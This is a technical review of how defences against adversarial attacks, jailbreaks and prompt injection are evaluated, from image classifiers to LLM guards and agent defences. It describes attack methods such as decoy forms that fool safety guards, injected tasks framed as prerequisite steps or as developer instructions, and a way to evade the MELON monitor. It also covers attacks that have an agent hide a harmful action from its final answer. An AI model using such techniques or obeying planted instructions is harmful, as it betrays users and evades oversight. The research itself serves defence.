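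Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had claimed, without formal proof, that these defences worked against attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not disprove the claims made for them.

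One of the broken defences resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers tested it with an attack that used a small, fixed set of these changes, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate on images it had originally classified correctly. They thought an attack covering many more changes would be computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging over random samples of the changes. The designers' attack had been too narrow because it fitted only the few changes they had chosen.

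Testers can check for gradient masking in several ways. An attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single large step, and an attacker with full access should do better than one who can only submit images. Random guessing shouldn't find failures that a gradient-based search has missed. The attack's success rate should rise as the attacker is allowed larger changes, and reach 100% when there is no limit. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably not working properly.

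Thermometer encoding, the image defence that turned out to weaken adversarial training, had shown one of these signs. When the two were combined, the designers' full-access attack left accuracy at 80%, but images they had built to fool a different model, without using the defended model's gradients, cut it to 67%.

Nicholas Carlini demonstrates a more extreme case in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He tests a defended classifier, published at a leading computer-security conference, that is 92% accurate on ordinary images. The designers' own attack should lower that accuracy, but when he runs it, accuracy rises to 100% on the sample he uses. Carlini reasons that if following the gradient in one direction raises accuracy, following it in the other should lower it. He changes one character in the code to reverse the sign, and accuracy falls to 5%.

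With language models, the search for an attack can fail even when the defence does nothing to obstruct it. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole token, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will help. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random. The attacker also usually aims for a compliant opening, which is only a stand-in for a harmful answer. A low success rate may therefore mean that the defence is strong, that it has disrupted the search, or that the search was poor to begin with.

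R2D2's results show a version of one of the warning signs. On Zephyr, GCG succeeded slightly more often than TAP, which doesn't need the model's gradients. On R2D2, TAP succeeded about eleven times as often as GCG. At the very least, R2D2 still had many weaknesses that GCG had missed. A tester could take TAP's successful prompts and measure how likely each one makes the compliant opening that GCG optimises for. If the opening is still unlikely, GCG's objective is a poor guide to where R2D2 fails.

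Li and colleagues found something similar with RMU, a defence meant to make a model unlearn hazardous knowledge. They used 43 questions about biology that could have dangerous uses. Human red-teamers, who had no 30-minute limit in this test, recovered answers at a rate 25.6 percentage points higher than the six automated attacks combined. The automated attacks had therefore missed a good deal of knowledge the model still had.

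Carlini says in his talk that he can tell within two days whether a new image defence works, but doubts that anyone can do this for a language-model defence. He accepts that text might be easier to defend, since a sentence can be changed in far fewer ways than an image. But he worries that even if someone solved the problem, nobody could confirm it.

### When resisting one attack weakens resistance to another

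Developers can train a model against more kinds of attack, but sometimes it can't resist them all equally well. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that this happens in a simple classification problem.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a classifier has to decide whether an input belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature has the value +1 or −1 and usually matches the correct class. The input also has 10,000 weak features, which are mostly random noise but lean towards the correct class by 0.02 on average. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but a classifier that adds them all up can be right about 98% of the time.

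One attacker may change every feature by up to 0.04, which is enough to make all the weak features favour the wrong class on average but has almost no effect on the strong one. A second attacker may change any features by any amount, as long as the changes add up to no more than 2. This is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but makes almost no difference if spread across 10,000 weak ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the first attacker but not the second, while one that uses only the weak features resists the second but not the first.

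Combining the strong and weak features doesn't help. Suppose the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. The input could come from class +1, after an attacker changed the weak features, or from class −1, after an attacker flipped the strong one. The two cases are statistically identical, so a classifier that gets more of one right will get more of the other wrong. Its average error rate across the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

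Resisting two kinds of attack at once is easier with real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Tramèr and Boneh trained one model to resist small changes spread across all the pixels, and it was 71.0% accurate against that attack. When the attacker could choose for each image between spread-out changes and changes concentrated on fewer pixels, accuracy fell to 16.4%. A model trained on both attacks was 61.1% accurate against the same attacker.

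Tramèr and Boneh compared this model with two others, each trained on only one kind of change, to see how much accuracy was lost by combining them. The model trained on concentrated changes was 66.2% accurate against them, and the model trained on spread-out changes was 71.0% accurate against those. Without any trade-off, a single model might therefore have reached 66.2% when the attacker could choose either kind. The combined model fell about 5 points short, much less than the 45 points it gained over the model trained only on spread-out changes.

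Training on several attacks can also produce gradient masking. In experiments on handwritten digits, models learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. This protected them from small changes to every pixel. They were still vulnerable to concentrated changes, but attacks that follow the gradient could miss this, because brightening a dark pixel had no effect until it crossed the threshold. A model trained on three kinds of change seemed to resist them all, but it was only 52% accurate when Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that don't use gradients.

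Defences can also do worse against combinations of known attacks. A CIFAR-10 model trained on both spread-out noise and small rotations or shifts was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to pick one of the two, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report a similar pattern for one OpenAI language model. A single jailbreak technique succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and a combination succeeded in five. Seven categories are too few to show how general this pattern is.

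There is less evidence that making a language model resist one kind of attack weakens it against another. Every attack Mazeika and colleagues tried succeeded less often overall against R2D2, though sometimes only slightly. To test for a trade-off, a developer could follow Tramèr and Boneh's method and train three copies of the same model, one on each of two attacks and one on both, then run both attacks on all three copies and the original. If the copy trained on both attacks resisted each one clearly less well than the copy trained on that attack alone, even with enough training on both, that would suggest a trade-off. If a copy trained on one attack resisted the other less well than the original did, the defence would have made the model more vulnerable to that other attack.

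## Tests on fixed attacks the defender has not seen

A cheap way to find out whether a defence is too narrow is to test it on existing attacks that its developer didn't use. How much such a test reveals depends on what the developer left out. Roughly from easiest to hardest for the defence, that could be:

- New strings from a known family: the developer trains on some of the strings that GCG finds and tests on others.
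- A whole family: the developer trains on GCG strings and tests on role-play prompts.
- New goals or tools: the attacker uses a familiar method to get a payment approved instead of an email forwarded, or targets an agent that writes code instead of one that reads messages.
- An unpublished collection: someone else writes the attacks and keeps them private, so that neither the developer nor the model's training data should contain them.

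The order can change, because an unpublished collection may be full of close copies of published prompts and so be easier than a new attack family.

### Leaving out one family at a time

A developer who has several attack families can hold each one back in turn, which is called leave-one-family-out testing:

1. Set aside every attack from one family.
2. Train and tune the defence on the other families.
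3. Measure the defence on the family set aside, and on harmless inputs it has not seen.
4. Start again from scratch with a different family set aside, until each has had its turn.

Splitting the attacks at random between building and testing the defence is easier, but it would put variants of the same attack in both sets, so it would only test the defence on new strings. The worst result for any attack family matters as well as the average, because an attacker can choose which family to use.

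In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), Nayan, Ji and colleagues used this method to test AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer wrote. Attackers often need many queries to do this, each a rewording of earlier ones. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier query in the session, if the two are similar enough. When a group of linked queries grows unusually large, a small neural network classifies it as an attack or not, based on the pattern and strength of the links.

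Of the four families, one produced queries by paraphrasing, one by optimisation, one by training an attacking model, and one by random mutation. For each family left out, the network classified about 2,000 groups, split evenly between attacks and harmless use. It caught 99.90% of one family and all of the other three, an average of 99.98%, with no false alarms.

These families all tend to send many similar queries, though, which is what AdvGuard looks for, so a family that is new to the network can still resemble the others. A harder test would leave out a family that extracts the prompt in one message, or one that makes each query look unrelated to the last. AdvGuard doesn't use the network until a group contains 30 queries. Until then it relies on a separate text classifier, which caught at least 95% of attack queries in one set of tests but only 69% in another.

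Four families is also a small sample. Even if Nayan and colleagues had drawn them at random from a wider range, a defence that passed all four could still, at 95% confidence, fail against about half of that range. The designers presumably knew about all four families when they decided to look for groups of similar queries, so leaving one out of the training data didn't hide it from them.

AdvGuard seems to have handled the new attack families better than it handled ordinary traffic. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks from the same four families with nine times as many harmless queries, the whole system caught between 91.14% and 100% of the attack queries and flagged up to 3.4% of the harmless ones.

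### Allowing for the strength of the attack

A poor result on a held-back family doesn't always mean that the defence failed to generalise, since some attacks are hard to stop even for a developer who knows about them. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem for image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Their measure, UAR (for unforeseen attack robustness), compares a model with others trained against the attack in question. For an attack A and a model M, it is

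UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

The values ε₁ to ε₆ are six attack strengths, from mild to severe. Acc is M's accuracy under the attack at a given strength, and ATA is the accuracy of a model trained against that attack at that strength.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that M's six accuracies add up to 250 percentage points and those of the specially trained models add up to 400. M's UAR is then 62.5. A score near 100 would mean M does about as well as if its developer had known about the attacks in advance, even if its accuracy is low.

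The measure can't be applied directly to language models, because text attacks have no natural scale of strength. But a tester can keep the idea behind its denominator by training a copy of the defence on the held-back attack. If the copy does much better than the original, the original failed to generalise. If it does no better, the attack is probably hard to stop, or the test set contains mistakes.

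### Training on plain harmful requests

In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), Obidov, Yu and colleagues test a defence that leaves a language model's weights unchanged but turns the output of some of its attention heads up or down. Attention heads determine which earlier words the model draws on. For each of five open models, the researchers trained the defence on just 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, then tested it on 235 prompts of each of nine types, one of which was undisguised harmful requests.

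The undefended models rejected an average of 71.2% of the harmful prompts. The average rose to 96.58% when the training prompts included plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and GCG strings, and to 96.44% when they included only plain requests. The R2D2 experiment lacked this kind of plain-request baseline. Here, the attack examples added almost nothing on average, so most of the improvement seems to have come from teaching the models to refuse harmful requests in general.

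The table compares training on plain requests with training on the attack itself. The rates are averages over the five models, and the last column is a simplified UAR that uses one attack strength instead of six.

| Attack | Rejected with no defence | Trained on plain requests | Trained on this attack | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG strings | 69.5% | 95.6% | 98.1% | 97 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 57.2% | 94.4% | 98.9% | 95 |

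By the same measure, the undefended models would score 71 and 58. Training on plain requests therefore closed most of the gap, although the developer had used neither attack.

Five of the six attack types that Obidov and colleagues count as unseen in their main experiment use a model's gradients to search for strings, as GCG does, so counting six types overstates the variety. The sixth, PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite prompts. After training on GCG strings alone, the defended models rejected 92.3% of PAIR prompts. This was the lowest rate for any of the nine types, but far above the 48.9% they rejected with no defence.

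The PAIR prompts in this test were fixed and had been written for the undefended models. When Obidov and colleagues ran PAIR afresh against models defended by training on plain requests, its success rate rose from 6.2% with the fixed prompts to 18.5%. The fixed prompts had correctly indicated that the defence helped, but they understated PAIR's success rate against it about threefold.

For comparison, Obidov and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning with the same small number of examples. The fine-tuned models rejected 96.14% of harmful prompts but gave helpful answers to only 24.64% of harmless ones. AttentionSwitch, trained on plain requests, still answered 98.52% of harmless prompts helpfully. Its refusal rate on innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to shoot a goal in football, rose only slightly, from 8.6% to 10.3%.

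### Holding back parts of an attack

When an attack has several parts, a tester can also hold back each part separately, as Kanwat (2026) did in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*. The study concerns guards, small models that judge whether a text is harmful before an application acts on it. Many applications give the guard the text in a form, with plain-text labels for the safety question and the document to be judged. An attacker can follow a harmful request with an imitation of this form that contains its own question and a harmless document. The guard may then judge the harmless document, known as the decoy, and let the whole text through.

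Kanwat trained a guard called Shieldstral to score a whole text at least as high as it would score the most harmful part. The tests used whole families of imitation forms that were left out of training, such as those with labels in certain languages. The decoys and the wording of the forged questions were also left out of training. The attack success rate fell from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, depending on the training run. These rates cover only requests that the guard flagged when there was no attack. The guard missed about half of the harmful test items even without an attack, both before and after training.

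Attacks with unseen decoys succeeded slightly less often than attacks with the usual ones. New attack families mattered much more for a simpler defence that Kanwat tested, a filter that flags any text containing labels from a fixed English list. The filter stopped every attack from the families used in training, but 23.2% of attacks from the held-back families succeeded.

All of those successes came from two families with non-English labels. The Spanish family succeeded 97.2% of the time and the Chinese family 88.4%. The filter would have looked perfect if all the held-back families had used English labels, and nearly useless if they had all used Spanish or Chinese. Because the average depends so heavily on which families testers choose to hold back, they should report each family separately.

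In Kanwat's main test, the imitation form always came after the harmful request, and only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples put it first. Kanwat then ran a search that could change the order and had access to the guard's score. It beat the trained guard on 47 of 50 requests, and in 34 of those cases the best attack put the form first. For 26 of the 47, harmless text with no imitation form also worked, so the trained guard had a more general weakness as well.

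Kanwat also trained a second version of the guard to give an attacked text the score that the original text would have received without the attack. Attacks from the held-back families succeeded against this version 2.1% of the time, almost as rarely as against the main version. But when Kanwat gave it harmless text followed by an imitation form containing a harmful document, it flagged only 0.8% of cases, while the main version flagged all of them. The second version had apparently learned to ignore whatever came after the form. The attack success rate couldn't show this failure because Kanwat calculated it only from attacks with harmless or borderline decoys.

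### A large fall on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found much larger differences between old and new attacks. Young tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, about 1,300 from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Nine of the guards have published figures for both groups, and all nine were less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

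These falls in accuracy are hard to interpret because the two groups contain different proportions of harmless prompts and attacks. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through will be right about nearly all the harmless prompts, so its accuracy will fall when they make up a smaller share of the test, even if it is no worse at spotting attacks.

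The last column below gives roughly corrected estimates of how many harmful prompts each guard caught. They assume that each guard's accuracy on harmless prompts was the same in both groups as it was overall.

| Guard | Accuracy on all prompts, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 91% → 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84% → 38% |
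| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 50% → 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 22% → 19% |

The correction removes nearly all of LlamaGuard's 26-point fall. LlamaGuard was bad at spotting harmful prompts whether or not they were new. The correction slightly increases Qwen3Guard's fall.

Young suggests that Granite might be a better choice than Qwen3Guard for a company that expects new attacks, because it lost so little accuracy on them. Granite did catch more of the new prompts than Qwen3Guard, but a guard that flagged prompts at random would also do equally well on old and new ones, and Granite wasn't far from random. It handled only 65.7% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with Qwen3Guard's 91.2%, so a fair comparison would first adjust the two guards to the same false-positive rate.

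Granite's score may also understate its ability. It correctly blocked about half of the harmful prompts, and Young reports that it let through only 12.5%. Young's program apparently couldn't interpret its answers to the rest, more than a third, as either verdict. In 11.1% of its responses, Granite had started carrying out the request instead of judging it.

Qwen3Guard's fall could have several causes. Its training data may have contained the public prompts, some of which date from 2022 and 2023. It may have learned to recognise openly harmful wording, which is common in the public prompts. Or the new prompts may be harder. Young disguised many of them as business or research questions, and the best of the ten guards caught only a quarter of those with a business disguise. In one example, a person claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's supplier database. An honest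 employee might ask something similar, although Young reports close agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts.

Young acknowledges that the results can't prove that training data leaked. Three further tests would help to separate the causes:

- Write new prompts that are as openly harmful as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard still catches about 90%, it hadn't merely memorised the public prompts.
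- Rewrite the public requests in the business style. If Qwen3Guard misses most of them, the disguise is to blame.
- Train a copy of Qwen3Guard on some of the disguised prompts and test it on the rest, as with the denominator in UAR. If the copy still misses most of them, they are hard to classify or badly labelled.

The sample is large enough to establish a fall of 57 points but too small to rank the guards with the smallest falls. Young gives a margin of error of ±8.2 points for the 145 new prompts, which is larger than Granite's fall. Some categories contain only ten prompts.

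The choice of prompts probably explains much of the contrast with AdvGuard. Young changed the wording, style and openness of the request together, and acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles expected to succeed. Nayan and colleagues left out families that shared the feature their own detector measured. Young tested other people's guards, while Nayan, Obidov and Kanwat each tested a defence they had designed. Both kinds of tester could choose attacks that suited them, though this doesn't make any of the results wrong.

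### How held-back attacks wear out

A public competition can produce more varied attacks than one research team. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe one in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. Participants planted instructions in material such as emails, code and web pages. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and not reveal that action in its final answer. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

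Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks as a fixed test and replayed them on the same 13 models and two others. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. It also depended heavily on which model the attacks had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who collected attacks only from weak models could easily conclude that a strong model had no weaknesses.

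The competition also shows that a new goal may add little to a test. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the agent's task as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Changing the tools made more difference, as the three most successful strategies against agents that called software tools were largely different from the top three against agents that wrote code or operated a computer screen.

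If a tester had given a developer half of those 63 attacks and kept the other half, the attacks kept back would have been new strings from a known family. The same thing happens by accident when a tester splits a large collection at random. Testers can avoid this by grouping near-copies first and keeping each group on one side of the split.

Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave British and American government institutes the full dataset. The attacks a laboratory received are now known attacks for that laboratory. Some laboratories had helped to design the scenarios, so they knew the attackers' goals from the start. The organisers hope to run new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models.

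An attack can become less useful as a test even before anyone shares its text. A developer who sees only the overall score can still use it to choose between versions of a defence, and one who learns which attacks succeeded can target repairs at them. A developer who has the full text can train on it, and once the text is public, it may also end up in other developers' training data. Testing a hosted model also sends the secret prompts to its developer's servers.

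A partly used collection can give a falsely reassuring score. Suppose that fresh attacks succeed 30% of the time, and that a developer has trained on 60 of the 100 attacks in a supposedly secret set, cutting their success rate to 2%. The set as a whole will then give a success rate of

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2%

which is less than half the true rate for fresh attacks.

To detect this, a tester needs fresh attacks of a similar kind and a model, M1, that its developer finished before anyone shared the old ones. If M2 is a later model, the wear on the old set is roughly

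[S(fresh, M2) − S(old, M2)] − [S(fresh, M1) − S(old, M1)]

The second bracket allows for differences in strength between the two sets. For example, if fresh attacks succeed 25% of the time on M2 and old ones 5%, while the rates on M1 are 30% and 35%, the wear is 25 percentage points. The tester shouldn't use a model that either set of attackers had practised on, since that would make their attacks look unusually strong.

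Old attacks can also fail by chance, which has to be distinguished from wear. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although nobody had repaired the models in response. Even for the more robust models, they report only that at least half of the attacks worked again. Half of last year's attacks may therefore fail against a model even if its developer has fixed nothing.

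The replayed attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was attacked in the competition, so the collection included attacks that participants had found by trying them on it. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but some of the difference probably comes from how Dziemian and colleagues assembled the test.

Developers should still repair their models with shared attacks, because doing so protects users from them. The repaired model just needs a different test.

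### Secrecy and reproducibility

Attacks that are kept secret stay useful as tests for longer, but their results are harder to check. Young withheld the most effective prompt templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't judge how many of the disguised questions were really harmful or how similar they were to one another. They can correct for the mix of harmful and harmless prompts only because Young published the totals.

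Kanwat took the opposite approach and released the code, the benchmark and a trained version of the guard. Kanwat also disclosed that the training data for the first round of experiments had included 380 of the 500 harmless texts in one of the test sets. Later runs kept the training and test data separate. This openness lets other researchers repeat the work and find mistakes, but any developer can now train on the attacks.

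Dziemian and colleagues published the scenarios and the testing software without most of the attacks, and they offer to test models on the full set on request. They also released 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, but had failed against every closed model they tried. Releasing only these attacks limits the harm the release could do but makes the public attacks a poor sample of the private ones. A defence that stops all 95 may still fail against the attacks that worked on stronger models.

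Testers can make results from a secret collection of attacks easier to trust without revealing the attacks. Before a test, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the collection, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. They can also have an independent institute run the test, and they can report the number of distinct templates and the result for each family. When they retire the collection, they can release it so that others can check it against the hash and repeat the test on old models. Releasing it could still do harm, because people may be using models on which the attacks work.

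## Attacks built after the defence is known

When Obidov and colleagues ran PAIR from scratch against their defended models, it succeeded three times as often as the fixed prompts had. Determined attackers also change attacks that fail, so testing how a defence will do against them requires letting the attack adapt.

### Propose, score, select, update

Most adaptive attacks follow the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues break into four steps:

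1. Propose: write one or more candidate inputs.
2. Score: run each one on the defended system and measure how close it came to the attacker's goal.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: revise the candidates, or the method that produces them, and start again.

The loop has four main forms:

- Gradient: GCG and similar searches, which Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable for text.
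- Reinforcement learning: a second language model writes the attacks, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights so that it writes more like the ones that scored well. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacking model gets five tries per session and sees the target's reply and a score after each.
- Evolutionary search: a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a program keeps the best results for the next round. Nasr and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write eight candidates at a time, and allowed up to 800 queries per scenario.
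- People: human attackers watch how the system responds and revise their text by hand.

Scoring is often the hardest step. Early attempts nearly always fail, so a score that records only success or failure doesn't show which attempts came closer to working. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let one language model attack others over several rounds in 21 scenarios. When they counted only the attacker's first message, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. To distinguish between failed attempts, Nasr and colleagues' search has another language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

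Such substitute scores can mislead. While attacking StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the high score was not a measure of how well StruQ worked. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule out successes of this kind.

### Ten detectors and thirteen image defences

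Under Kerckhoffs' principle, defenders assume the attacker knows the design. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) measured how much that knowledge helped attackers against ten methods of detecting adversarial images. They tested an attacker who didn't know there was a detector, one who knew how its developers had trained it and could train a similar one to practise on, and one who had the detector itself.

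One of the ten methods retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra class for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of the images made by an attacker who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and on average they had to change the images only about 10% more than before the retraining. A similar method used a separate detector. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function, in which "detected" was another class to avoid, and their usual attack on it also succeeded every time.

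Against the attacker with full knowledge of the defence, five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

By 2020, nearly all new image defences came with some kind of adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. Florian Tramèr and three colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse, unchanged, an attack that had beaten an earlier defence.

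One of the thirteen was a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores shift. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr's team noticed that standard attacks produce images for which the classifier's confidence is unusually high or its scores are unusually easy to shift, and that the detector was responding to these traits. They therefore altered the attack image until the classifier gave it almost the same scores as an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught at most 17% of attacks, and none once the attack also accounted for the noise. The accuracy of another defence, which masked gradients on purpose, fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

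All of these attacks used known techniques. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr's team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because someone has to study each defence and tailor the attack to it.

That conclusion may not hold for language models, because programs can now do some of the studying. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, describes giving coding assistants such as Claude Code the source code of three defences against prompt injection. The assistants found hidden prompts and assumptions in the code and wrote attacks to exploit them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

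### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques:

- Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the outside text) and RPO (which adds a prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks).
- Training on existing attacks: Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which target prompt injection.
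- Filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel and MELON, which rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

They distinguish three levels of access: full access to the model's weights and gradients, queries that return the probability of each possible token, and queries that return only text. They used gradients only against RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacks, on RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, needed token probabilities because their scores depended partly on how likely the target model was to produce the attacker's desired words.

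They tested the other eight defences with evolutionary search and human attackers in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, messages and travel bookings and may come across planted instructions. When the search attacked a filter, it also had access to the filter's verdict and confidence score.

For three of the defences, Nasr and colleagues give a low rate under fixed attacks alongside the adaptive rate:

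| Defence | Attack success rate, fixed attacks | Attack success rate, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

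Many of the successful attacks presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. This helps explain why Prompt Sandwiching failed. Reminding the agent of the user's request does little good if the agent treats the malicious task as part of that request. The attacks on StruQ were often written to look like instructions from the system's developer.

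### The same attacks without the defence

The 1% in the table makes Spotlighting look more effective than it is. In Nasr and colleagues' detailed results, that figure comes from using Spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, which is itself a defence. Without Spotlighting, the same fixed attack succeeded against Meta SecAlign only 5% of the time. The next table shows that Spotlighting hardly affected even the fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

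| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The Protect AI row leaves out some malicious tasks that the filter made impossible by accident, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

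Of these defences, only PIGuard stopped a substantial share of the adaptive attacks. The same was true on the three other models in the study, where it stopped roughly a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their limited robustness if tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

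Nasr and colleagues also conclude that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. That fits three of their four models but not GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. With 80 scenarios, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the search ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would beat GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

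The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who tested with only that attack could not have told the defences apart or seen that the model needed one.

### People against automated search

More than 500 people took part in Nasr and colleagues' human test, an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for the agent to come across, then watched its reasoning and tool use. Between them, they beat all 40 challenges.

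Human participants and the automated search attempted the same 29 scenarios. As a group, the participants succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because a scenario counted as beaten if any participant beat it, whereas the search had a single run. Only three people attempted every scenario. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The group therefore found weaknesses that one automated run missed, but the results don't show that a typical human attacker is better than the search.

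The competition also compared defended and undefended versions of the same scenario, and some results look odd. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard probably didn't make the agent easier to attack. Shorter attacks earned more points, so a participant who found a working attack had good reason to submit many trimmed versions, each of which could count as another success. The success rate per submission therefore depends partly on how early someone found the first working attack.

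### Eight defences for agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result some months earlier with smaller models, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on an agent built on Vicuna-7B, and six of them on an agent built on Llama 3 8B. The defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, a paraphrasing step and fine-tuning on failed attacks.

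Plain injected instructions succeeded in 56% of 100 test cases on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the undefended Llama agent. Most of the defences lowered these rates, and fine-tuning cut Vicuna's to 12%. That result may slightly overstate how well fine-tuning works, since the fine-tuning examples came from the same benchmark as the test and Zhan and colleagues kept the version that performed best.

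They then gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, and used GCG and related methods to find a string to add to each injected instruction. To evade a detector, they searched for a string that would make the agent obey the instruction and the detector classify the text as harmless, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with images. One fine-tuned detector that had caught 61% of the plain injections caught 1% of the new attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent. The adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time against every defence on both agents.

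Zhan and colleagues point out that this is higher than the success rate without a defence, but that earlier rate comes from a weaker attack. Their smaller test on AgentDojo has a fairer baseline. An optimised attack succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with no defence, 7 with a warning in the prompt and 5 with a language model acting as a detector. The defences may have helped somewhat, though 16 cases are too few to be sure.

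### How much it helps to know the defence

Unlike a fixed attack, an adaptive attack can use feedback from the defended system and knowledge of how the defence works. The tests on MELON make it possible to estimate these two advantages separately.

MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise whatever the agent's tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from instructions hidden in the data, and MELON raises an alarm.

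With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the fixed attack got past MELON 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because it happened to find text that triggered the malicious action only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search full details of MELON, it soon found a more reliable method, telling the agent to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

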